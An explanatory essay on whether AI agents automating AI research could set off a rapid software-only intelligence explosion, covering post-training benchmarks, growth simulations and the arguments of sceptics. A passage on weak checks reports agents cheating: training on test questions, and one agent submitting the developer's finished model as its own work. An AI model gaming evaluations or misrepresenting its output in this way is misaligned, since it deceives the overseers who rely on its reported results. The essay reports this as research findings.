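| Model tested | All seven tests (weighted) | Competition maths | School maths | Calling software functions | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5 | 1.7 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Base model shown a few examples | 18.1 | 5.1 | 45.0 | 1.7 | 22.6 |
| Post-trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 5.0 | 41.0 | 75.9 | 25.5 |
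| Post-trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 94.4 | 30.1 |
| Post-trained by TrainExplorer | 39.0 | 11.4 | 78.5 | 92.0 | 31.8 |
| Post-trained by the developers | 51.1 | 29.2 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 36.2 |

Between March and November 2026, the gap between the best agents and the developers more than halved. TrainExplorer gives the model GLM-5.2 a library of more than 300 research papers and makes it change one part of the training at a time. The same model scored only 31.7 when run in Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent.

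The comparison with the developers favors the agents because they trained a separate specialist model for each test. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents for a single all-round model instead. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight chips, spent 104 hours improving a base model with 4 billion parameters, without research advice from people. They raised its average score on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the developer's own version. On a second set of tests, which the agents didn't know existed, their model scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9. The project cost about $12,000.

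These agents were far more capable than the models they trained, whereas an explosion requires AI that can improve models as good as itself. The evidence that AI can do this is weaker. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an early experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a full-sized commercial model. With only about 2,400 training examples, the post-trained model came close to the released model's scores on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. But the experiment measured behaviour rather than research ability.

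Their main experiment, on smaller models, shows how quickly the work can go when feedback is fast. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried took about 30 minutes to train. For seven of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that many quick trials help than that the agents had better ideas.

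### New ability or old ability drawn out

Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that a model already gained in pretraining. If so, the fast improvements would stop once the model could reliably use everything it had learned.

Some of the PostTrainBench gains are clearly of this kind. On the graduate-level science questions, guessing would score 25 per cent, but the base models averaged 8.5 because they often gave answers in the wrong format. Giving the models a few examples, without any training, produced about two-thirds of the overall improvement that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 per cent fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Newer agents have gone further, but they are still weak at competition maths, where correct formatting helps less.

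The developers' score of 29.2 in competition maths suggests that post-training can do much more than correct formatting. But Zhou and colleagues note that the developer of the Qwen3 models, one of which they used in their experiment, distilled its small models from its larger ones. Their agents couldn't consult a stronger model, but much of the public data the agents used had come from stronger models. During an intelligence explosion, a company's best model would have no stronger model to learn from, so both results are too optimistic a guide to how much it could gain from post-training.

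A leading model can still learn from its own successes. In the coding-puzzle experiment from the earlier table, language models wrote puzzles and proposed solutions, a Python interpreter ran the solutions and rejected the wrong ones, and the models then trained on the correct ones. The gain of more than 22 comes from a test that allowed 100 attempts at each problem, so training helped the models solve problems they had previously failed 100 times. But the gain was much bigger when they had only ten attempts, which suggests that much of the benefit came from solving problems more reliably that they could already sometimes solve.

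Greater reliability would still make a big difference to an AI workforce. A researcher that finds a bug every time is far more useful than one that finds it once in 100 attempts. But reliability can't exceed 100 per cent, so a loop that only makes existing abilities more reliable must eventually stop.

### When reinforcement learning stops being quick

In the 2023 figures, learning from human demonstrations and preferences took 0.31 per cent of the compute used for training. On the chips used for a three-month pretraining run, that would take less than seven hours. The figure predates the long reinforcement learning runs behind reasoning models, so it is a poor guide to how much compute a leading company now uses. If reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining on the same chips, it would take just as long, and only small amounts of further training would still be quick.

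Compute accounts for only part of the delay, because the model has to finish each attempt before the attempt can be scored. If teaching the company's automated researchers to do eight-hour tasks takes 100 rounds of training, and each round waits for the results of the last, the attempts alone take 800 hours, or 33 days, however many chips the company has. The company can shorten this by training on attempts that slightly older versions of the model started, or by making the AI work faster. But the tasks that matter most for automating research are long, so this kind of training tends to become slower as the self-improvement loop advances.

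By contrast, searching for a good training method might not need much compute. Zhou and colleagues' agents had 32 chips for 104 hours, or about 3,300 chip-hours. The same search on a model 250 times as large would take about 830,000 chip-hours if compute grew in proportion to model size. A company with 100,000 similar chips could supply that in just over eight hours if the work divided perfectly among them. In practice, the work wouldn't divide perfectly, and teaching a leading model difficult tasks would take many more attempts, but the calculation suggests that waiting for results could be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of chips.

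### Data that a machine can check

Fast training also needs suitable data. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for AI that is better than they are. Companies already get around this in maths and coding, where models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed.

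Automatic checking accounts for much of the benefit. Davidson and colleagues report a version of the coding-puzzle experiment in which a small model trained on a larger one's solutions. The small model's score rose from 7.5 to 21.5 per cent with unchecked solutions, and to 38.2 per cent when the interpreter checked them first, which is more than twice the gain.

A program can pass or fail a test in a second, but many fields have no such check. A biologist might wait two weeks for cells to grow, which is long enough to run more than a million one-second tests one after another. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

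A software explosion could start without better biologists, because AI systems can quickly test many changes to AI software. But slow feedback could hold back some AI research. A researcher may not know whether a new direction was worth pursuing until a large training run finishes months later. This makes judgement, already a relative weakness of AI researchers, one of the hardest skills to train quickly.

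Even in maths, someone has to decide what to check. Google DeepMind says it could set up most of AlphaEvolve's experiments on more than 50 open problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that these experts spent many months working out the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

Agents also exploit weak checks. In the PostTrainBench experiments, a review of newly evaluated agents flagged 23 violations, mostly for training on the test questions or close copies of them. The best-performing agent, Claude Opus 4.6, committed 12 of them in 84 runs. Another agent gave up training its model and submitted the developer's finished version instead. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4 per cent of their agents' 1,601 runs for cheating. They also found that methods optimised for a single test didn't work more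 widely, so agents had to improve scores on several tests at once.

Honest mistakes may be harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues' agents noticed when training examples had the wrong format, length or difficulty, but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research involving hard-to-supervise tasks contains systematic errors that nobody detects. It also argues that agents with the same weights and training data tend to make related mistakes, so adding more agents wouldn't necessarily help. In a fast loop, each version of a model could learn such errors from the previous one.

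### How soon one base model runs out

Post-training gains flatten quickly in the available experiments. In PostTrainBench, agents raised the average score from 7.5 per cent to between 10 and 12 per cent in the first hour. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, although GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. Gains also flattened in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where all four agents had settled on the same public dataset within the first hour and the alternatives they tried later scored lower.

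A plateau could mean that the base model can't improve much further or that the agent has run out of ideas. Newer agents got much better results from the same four base models, so the agents must have largely caused the early PostTrainBench plateaus. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) cites research by Lim and colleagues which found that post-training agents can fix technical faults but rarely reconsider their strategy. TrainExplorer's agents did better than Claude Code and changed strategy more often (37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent). But Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of ideas their agents tried and how well the agents did, so TrainExplorer's library of papers may have mattered more than its more frequent changes of strategy.

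Better agents can raise the plateau, but not indefinitely on one base model. Suppose the first round of post-training is worth three doublings of training compute, and each later round is worth half as many doublings as the one before. The total would never exceed six doublings, or a 64-fold gain, no matter how many rounds followed. A company could get most of that gain in a few weeks, after which it would need a new base model to go much further.

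The new model could also make old techniques more productive. Davidson and colleagues note that many post-training methods work only once a model is large enough, so a better base model could start another run of quick gains. Meanwhile, the improved AI researchers could look for better pretraining methods. Progress might then come in bursts, with rapid gains after each new base model and slower ones while the company trains the next.

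## How large and how long an explosion might be

An r above 1 means only that progress speeds up for a while. The acceleration ends once r falls below 1, as it must when software nears its effective limits. By then, the company might have gained anywhere from a few months to more than a decade of extra progress. In August 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden published a simulation for Forethought that estimates how much progress would fit into one year.

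The simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies thinking 30 times as fast. From then on the company gets no new chips, and nobody slows the work down to understand it, make it safe or assess the legal risks. Davidson and Houlden chose a range for each of four inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in the pace of software progress at full automation | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
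| r just after the jump | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to effective limits, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on research labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With the exponent at 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress about 23 per cent faster. The exponent is half of Forethought's λ of 0.6 because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of software progress to experiment compute.

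### Why three years of progress takes six years of software

The results are in years of total AI progress, where one year is the progress that better software and more compute together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has contributed half. With compute fixed, all the progress has to come from software, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress. On their measure, software has recently doubled about every three months, so six years' worth is 24 doublings.

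If full automation doubled the speed of software progress, AI progress would only keep its recent overall pace, because the doubling would make up for the missing compute growth. The median eightfold speed-up would make overall progress four times as fast as it has been recently.

### One run, doubling by doubling

The procedure repeats two steps. It first multiplies the length of the latest doubling by

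2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p is the exponent on research labour. It then lowers r by a constant amount, chosen so that r reaches zero exactly at the effective limits.

With the median inputs, the first doubling of software takes an eighth of three months, or 11.4 days. The exponent in the formula is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05, so the next doubling takes about 97 per cent as long, or 11 days. The limits are 88 doublings away, or 11 years of total progress, so r falls by 1.2/88 with each doubling and is 1.19 after the first. The table shows this run for six years' worth of progress.

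| Total progress so far | Time since full automation | r | Length of next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days |
| 1 year | 2.7 months | 1.09 | 9.2 days |
| 2 years | 5.0 months | 0.98 | 8.6 days |
| 3 years | 7.3 months | 0.87 | 9.7 days |
| 4 years | 10.3 months | 0.76 | 13.8 days |
| 5 years | 15.1 months | 0.65 | 27 days |
| 6 years | 26.4 months | 0.55 | 79 days |

The first year brings about 4.4 years of progress. But the acceleration lasts less than five months, and the pace peaks at only a third above its level just after the jump.

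### The headline results

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from their ranges. The table gives their results before rounding.

| Total progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round these to one significant figure and conclude that an explosion has about a 60 per cent chance of packing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance of packing in more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. But they do defend the rough claim that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

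Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants, one of which makes the company spend part of each software gain on shortening training runs. This barely changes the results, whereas in Forethought's other simulation retraining at least doubled the length of an explosion. The other simulation measured the time until capability became infinite, which depends on how sharply progress accelerates. Progress in the first year depends much more on the initial jump, and Davidson and Houlden had already allowed for training time when they estimated the size of that jump.

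The other variant lets AI speed up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. This raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from about 17 to 32 per cent, even though AI uses up some of the easy ideas before full automation. The main simulation already allowed for those ideas by lowering r and the distance to the limits. The gradual version starts earlier and removes both reductions, so its median r is 1.7 and its limits are three years further away.

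### Which inputs matter most

Repeating the traced run with one input changed at a time shows how much each input matters. The table gives the years of total progress made in the first year of each run.

| Input changed | At its low value | At its median | At its high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| r | 1.0 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| Distance to limits | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Exponent on research labour | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

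Only a high r produces more than ten years' worth of progress. The explosion then stops when software reaches its limits, which takes about eight months with r at 3.6. The distance to those limits looks less important in these results because r is modest in the other runs, so progress slows long before software reaches them.

Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate for r of about 3, which already allows for fixed experiment compute, and lower it twice to reach their median of 1.2. They first adjust for the fixed scale of hardware. OpenAI measured progress in image recognition at a fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months, compared with Epoch AI's nine, so they multiply 3 by 9/16 to get 1.7. They then lower r to 1.2 because researchers will have used up more of the good ideas by about 2030.

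Ho and Whitfill's labour-only return for OpenAI is much lower, at 0.64 even when converted to Forethought's measure of software. At that return, the first year after full automation would bring only about a year and a half of progress.

The most dramatic runs are the least believable. Ten years of progress in one year means 80 doublings, or one every four and a half days on average. With r at 3.6 and the other inputs at their medians, software at one point doubles in about 19 minutes, which is too short for most experiments to finish. Ord's argument about generation time applies here. A company that needed a month to produce each new model could achieve 80 doublings in a year only if each model were about 100 times better than the last in Forethought's units.

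### How big the initial jump could be

Nobody has observed full automation, so estimates of the initial jump rely on surveys and simple models. Davidson and Houlden report that researchers who were asked directly about abundant research labour expected progress to become about ten times as fast. Asking about each source of the speed-up separately gave an estimate of 28 times as fast. A third survey asked how much each person would slow down with less compute, and the answers implied progress 21 times as fast.

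Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a 15-fold speed-up in progress. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because some of them duplicate one another's work. Having every researcher think 30 times as fast speeds it up more, by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5, because faster thinking doesn't add to the duplication. Multiplying the two factors gives 15. Their median estimate is lower, at eight, partly because they expect weaker AI systems to have already found some of the easy improvements.

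The workforce could be much bigger than 30 copies for each employee. Chan and colleagues estimate 2 million to 200 million AI researchers. For a company with 1,000 researchers, an exponent of 0.3 gives speed-ups of about 10 times at the low end of that range, 20 times in the middle and 39 times at the high end. The speed-up therefore varies only about fourfold across a hundredfold range of workforce sizes.

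Their estimate assumes that the company uses all the chips that run its models for research, leaving none for customers. But the workforce would keep growing. Chan and colleagues expect it to grow 100-fold within months or years even if efficiency gains continue at their present rate. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### A ceiling on parallel work

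Forethought's simulation, like the standard growth equation, sets no limit on how much a large enough workforce could speed up progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. If today's engineers, using today's tools, tried to improve a robot factory, they wouldn't double its productivity within ten minutes, however many of them there were, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

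Trammell therefore adds a second input to the usual model, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever allows people or AI systems to divide up research, carry out the parts at the same time and combine the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example. At any given time, this technology limits how much research labour a company can use, and labour beyond that limit adds nothing.

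Suppose the company with 1,000 researchers can run 20 million AI researchers but can find useful work for only 100,000 at once. With the exponent of 0.3, research then speeds up fourfold instead of 20-fold. Doubling the AI workforce wouldn't speed it up further until the company found better ways to divide the work.

Trammell gives two reasons to expect such a ceiling in AI research. Experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. A million AI researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and spread out across the promising directions. Copies of one model are bad at this because they tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins.

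AI researchers would be easier to coordinate than human ones in other respects. New copies would start with everything the old ones know, and they could share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once, when AI takes over from people. Raising it further after that would require more research.

How quickly the ceiling rises determines whether it prevents an explosion, delays one, or has no effect. If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the ceiling makes no difference. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the software improves, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation makes progress faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

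Nobody has measured which of these is closest to the truth. Trammell still expects automating research to produce a technological explosion, and he objects mainly to forecasts of its timing. In Forethought's simulation, a low ceiling would first reduce the initial jump, and with a jump near the bottom of the range, the first year brings only about a year of progress. But the ceiling applies to the number of researchers, so it would restrain a company less if its AI researchers were becoming smarter.

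### How far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the effective limits by comparing AI with the human brain. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is that a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. If the AI and the human are equally good researchers, AI training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. Both figures are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden allow for a gain of anywhere from 100 to a million times.

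The brain isn't the limit either, and they list seven ways in which learning could be more efficient than a person's.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| Learning only what is relevant to the job | 3 times | 10 times |
| Better-quality material | 3 times | 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 times | 100 times |
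| Combining the advantages of the ablest people | 3 times | 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 times | 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 times | 10 times |

The first row has the clearest basis. A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. The Chinchilla research on language models recommends about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable number, so by that standard the brain has far too little data for its size. Applying the same research to the brain suggests that a smaller network with more data could match it using about 30,000 times less computation. Evolution couldn't take advantage of this, because an animal would have to live for thousands of years to take in enough data. But the brain may not follow the same rule as language models.

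Multiplying the low guesses gives an improvement of nearly 10,000 times, or about four tenfold gains, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14 tenfold gains. Davidson and Houlden suspect that some of the improvements overlap, so they reduce the upper figure to ten. Adding the two to six tenfold gains needed to match the brain gives a total of six to 16. Recent AI progress has been equivalent to about one tenfold increase in training compute a year, so the total amounts to six to 16 years of progress at that rate.

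These ranges look more precise than the evidence allows. The list gives no reason why better teaching material could bring a 300-fold gain but not a 30,000-fold one, or why a better learning algorithm could bring only a 30-fold gain. Known physical limits don't rule out much larger gains. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this input involves a fair amount of guesswork and is a massive uncertainty, but the simulation assigns zero probability to limits more than 16 years away. A wider range would make very large explosions more likely. In the traced run, moving the limits from 11 to 30 years away would raise the first year's progress from 4.4 to about 6.6 years.

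Past efficiency gains are some reason for caution in the other direction. Epoch AI found that the training efficiency of models at GPT-2's level improved about 100-fold in three years, and it found no examples of much bigger gains over any period. But those figures measure how much less compute developers needed to reproduce an existing ability. The limits in the simulation concern how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute. There may be more room for that, because any given ability requires some minimum amount of compute, however good the software.

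How r changes as software approaches its limits matters even more than how far away those limits are. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily from the start, reaching half its initial value when software has gone through half of the doublings available to it. They admit that this assumption could be badly wrong in either direction. If r stayed at 1.2 until software was very close to its limits, the traced run would produce ten years of progress in a little over ten months, rather than 4.4 years of progress in twelve months.

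A late slowdown is common in other kinds of growth. Ord's example is the S-shaped curve of a population filling its habitat, where crowding has almost no effect at first and dominates at the end. On that curve, a population at a tenth of its maximum still grows at 90 per cent of its original rate. In the traced run, by contrast, r has already fallen by about nine-tenths when software reaches a tenth of its ceiling. AI software may not behave like a population, and shortages of experiment compute could make r fall early. But Davidson and Houlden's straight-line decline is a convenient assumption, and a different one could change their 20 per cent figure substantially.

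### What a million-fold gain would mean

"Years of AI progress" is abstract, so Davidson and Houlden illustrate it with past models. It took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, to the first version of ChatGPT, and another three to reach o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. An explosion would start from a much higher level, with AI that already matches human experts in every part of AI research.

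They also use an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research of what a million-fold increase in effective training compute, about six years of progress at the recent rate, would bring. Greenblatt guesses that a company could use it to run 1,000 times as many copies of its AI, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, would end up with 30 million, thinking 120 times as fast as people.

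Greenblatt measures the gain in quality by rank within a profession. He guesses that a million-fold increase in effective compute improves an AI researcher's rank by a factor of 100 million. If the median technical employee at a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world, going from median to best is a thousandfold improvement in rank. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 100 million is 2.7 steps of that size, so each of the 30 million would be nearly three times as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median.

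This is well beyond what anyone can check, because no human researcher is even one such step above the best. In the traced run, the company would reach this point after about 26 months.

### Why other forecasts give different durations

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued for an intelligence explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a transition of days or weeks plausible. The shortest of these durations would require a company to improve its AI without waiting for training runs or long experiments.

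*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is closer to Forethought's results but still much faster than the traced run. Davidson and Houlden describe its median forecast as eight months from a "superhuman coder", roughly the level at which their own simulation starts, to a "superintelligent AI researcher". They very roughly estimate that gap at six years of progress. The scenario then takes another five months to reach AI that is superintelligent in every field. If those months contain four years of progress, the total is ten years of progress in 13 months. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of an explosion faster than this at about 20 per cent.

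Davidson and Houlden make their forecast by extrapolating from the returns to past research. Kokotajlo and Lifland base theirs more on how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without help from AI, and on how much AI would speed them up. For example, if a step would take people ten years alone and AI makes the work 15 times as fast on average, the step would take eight months.

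The result then depends on how quickly the speed-up grows. *AI 2027* puts it at five times for the superhuman coder and 417 times for an AI that surpasses human researchers. In the traced run, the pace of software progress rises only from eight times the recent rate to about 11 times before it falls. Fitting six years of progress into eight months on a fixed stock of chips would require an average pace of 18 times the recent rate.

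The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since built the AI Futures Model, in which "research taste" means a researcher's skill at choosing what to work on. Trammell lists better research taste among the gains that don't depend on having more researchers, and expects it to improve much faster in AI than in people. If he is right, an explosion could be shorter than an estimate based only on the number of AI copies, because better choices would get more out of each experiment even after the company ran out of useful work for extra researchers.

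## Where proponents and sceptics disagree, and what would test it

Sceptics of the software-only hypothesis may still expect AI to transform the economy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly of Epoch AI, don't find an intelligence explosion plausible, but they expect AI to make the economy double every year or two, according to the description of the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They expect the change to come from AI doing jobs throughout the economy, while proponents think it could begin inside one AI company working on its own software.

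The best-known proponents are Davidson and Eth at Forethought, Kokotajlo and Lifland at the AI Futures Project, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. Proponents and sceptics work from the same estimates of r, some above 1 and some below. They disagree mostly about where good ideas come from, what else a skilled AI researcher could do, and how much an AI company can learn without customers.

### Does insight come from thinking or from compute?

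A huge AI workforce could keep improving software on the same chips if software improves mainly because capable people think hard about it. Erdil thinks good ideas mainly follow from having more compute, in which case the extra AI workers would soon have little left to find.

The best evidence for Erdil's side comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the biggest past gains grew with scale. Measured logarithmically, the Transformer and the "Chinchilla" balance between model size and data made up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold improvement the researchers could explain. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, so progress could have looked steady even in years with few new inventions.

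Researchers at AI companies also expect compute to matter. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five of them to imagine AI giving their companies 900 times as much research labour. The main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably still hold back progress. Even so, progress could be far faster than it is today.

Proponents can point to the NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest in which Muon appeared. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses it to measure algorithmic progress. Extra hardware can't explain the roughly 20-fold cut in training time, because every entry uses eight H100 chips and must reach the same standard. But contestants could borrow ideas that others had found with far more compute, and each attempt takes only minutes, so they could run many experiments.

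*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this more directly by measuring "experimental taste", the skill of designing experiments and learning from the results. Each AI model directed research on eight tasks, with 40 hours of computing on one H100 per attempt. A separate agent wrote all the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

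The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Making Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments also seemed to raise its efficiency 1.38-fold, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain.

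On these tasks, better judgement does replace chips. This matters a great deal for the AI Futures Project's model, in which improving taste can sustain an acceleration by itself. It does so in 51 per cent of simulations with Kokotajlo's settings, and in 88 per cent when Jaffe and Sherburn substitute the growth rate they measured. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is still below its threshold of 15 per cent a point, but they left out taste, which could also change that conclusion. The TasteVal trend implies that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes experiment compute about 15 per cent more productive, in addition to the gains from better AI labour. Together, the two effects exceed the threshold for most of the plausible range, but only if AI directs all the research. If a third of spending still goes to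 human researchers, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions.

Sceptics can find support in the same experiment, where the quality of a model's final result, regardless of how much compute it used, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. The two trends can differ because progress flattens during a run. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a slightly better model passes the expert's final score many hours earlier, which gives it a large multiplier. Much of the recent acceleration may therefore reflect AI reaching familiar results sooner.

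Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for originality and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for anyone to invent something as important as the Transformer, so the result doesn't show whether AI could.

### Would a superhuman AI researcher be good at anything else?

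Someone could accept the software explosion and still expect a much smaller effect on the world, if they doubt that AI built for research would also be good at medicine or running a company.

Cunningham and colleagues show how software progress could keep speeding up while progress in broad ability slows down. Suppose 1 per cent better software makes further software progress 1.1 per cent faster, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Better software also makes AI more useful in the wider economy, but suppose this benefit weakens by 0.2 per cent with each 1 per cent improvement. Progress in broad ability then accelerates only if 1.1 − 0.2 is above 1. It is 0.9, so progress in broad ability would slow down.

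This could happen because algorithms are easy to score and computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while good data on other kinds of work may be scarce.

Narrow AI skills could also stall the feedback loop. If AI could improve only the steps that make up half of a company's training cost, it could at most double training efficiency, even by making those steps free.

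Nathan Lambert is a sceptic for nearly the opposite reason. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he argues that current AI progress is broad rather than narrow, with systems becoming reliable at many tasks they used to fail but not superhuman at particular ones. If he is right, improvements carry over well to other tasks, but no AI becomes the superhuman researcher needed to drive the feedback loop. An AI system can't be both too narrow to matter outside research and too broad to excel at research, so evidence for one of these sceptical arguments weakens the other.

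The AI Futures Project expects research skill to carry over quickly, within five months in *AI 2027*. The best argument for this is that a company with millions of automated researchers could set them to work on whatever its AI does badly, including designing training tasks for other professions. AI research also involves choosing problems and interpreting ambiguous results, so a system that was good only at code wouldn't have automated all of it.

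The obvious objection to the first argument is that some feedback is slow, and a million researchers can't make a clinical trial finish sooner. The second argument is stronger, but it applies only after full automation. A company whose AI does nine-tenths of the research could have a fast research loop and still rely on people for the same judgement that other professions need.

In part of the TasteVal experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Both fell by more than half, but the newer model remained far ahead, so there is no sign that AI improves more slowly at the messy versions of the tasks. The evidence is thin, because neither fall was statistically significant and no human expert attempted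 the messy versions. It also comes from AI research, where the models could build substitute tests from public data, which a doctor with an unusual patient cannot do.

### Can an AI company learn enough without customers?

Erdil and Besiroglu now run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, which fits with their doubts about an intelligence explosion. On this view, AI improves largely through use. A company may not learn that its AI bookkeeper misreads handwritten invoices until small businesses start relying on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, similarly argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI has to learn much of what matters from real use, and that safety requirements and slow-moving organisations limit how fast this can happen.

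Deployment also pays for chips and generates data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this economic feedback already operates within individual AI companies. Because these companies were selling AI throughout the years of rapid progress, the historical record can't show how fast they would have progressed without customers.

Davidson and Eth's side can fairly reply that the software loop requires AI to master only one job, AI research, which people already do at AI companies. An AI company's own code, failed experiments and internal discussions are training data for that job, whereas a bookkeeping company would have to supply the equivalent data for bookkeeping. A better model can also join the loop before its public release, since Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview for research before the public could use it. Customers of earlier models presumably helped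 to pay for Mythos Preview, but the hypothesis assumes that the company already owns its chips.

That reply works for the loop itself but much less well for abilities outside AI research. People who doubt that research skill carries over to other fields therefore have more reason to think that deployment matters than people who expect automated researchers to learn other professions from simulations and existing records.

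### Giving researchers different amounts of compute

Ho and Whitfill argue that we have already learned most of what we can from statistics on past progress, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. They propose, among other experiments, randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

Random assignment matters because a correlation between compute use and scores doesn't show which causes the other. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), AI agents that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. But those agents may have used more compute because their searches were already going well.

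A trial that varied only compute would show how useful extra compute is with today's number of researchers. The dispute is about what happens when researchers become plentiful, so a better trial would vary labour too. The table applies the standard formula for combining labour and compute, with equal weights, to such a trial and shows how many times more research a team would produce with four times as much compute.

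| How easily labour replaces compute | Ordinary team | Ten times as much labour |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 2.3 | 1.5 |

If extra compute helped the larger team much more than the smaller one, sceptics would be right that chips become the bottleneck. An equal or smaller benefit would favour proponents.

Such a trial is affordable with AI agents. An average TasteVal run cost $282 with the best model and $9,123 with a human expert. Comparing two compute budgets, with 48 runs at each, would cost about $27,000 for agents or $876,000 for people, plus about $14,000 in chip time if one group had four times the compute. A trial with people would give a better picture of past research, but METR (2026) warns that even trials comparing researchers with and without AI help are very difficult to run accurately.

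The result could understate the importance of chips, because teams can reuse published ideas that took others a lot of compute to develop. It could also overstate their importance, because a trial lasting a few days gives a large team little time to reorganise around scarce chips. And the effect of moving from one chip to four is weak evidence about a company with hundreds of thousands.

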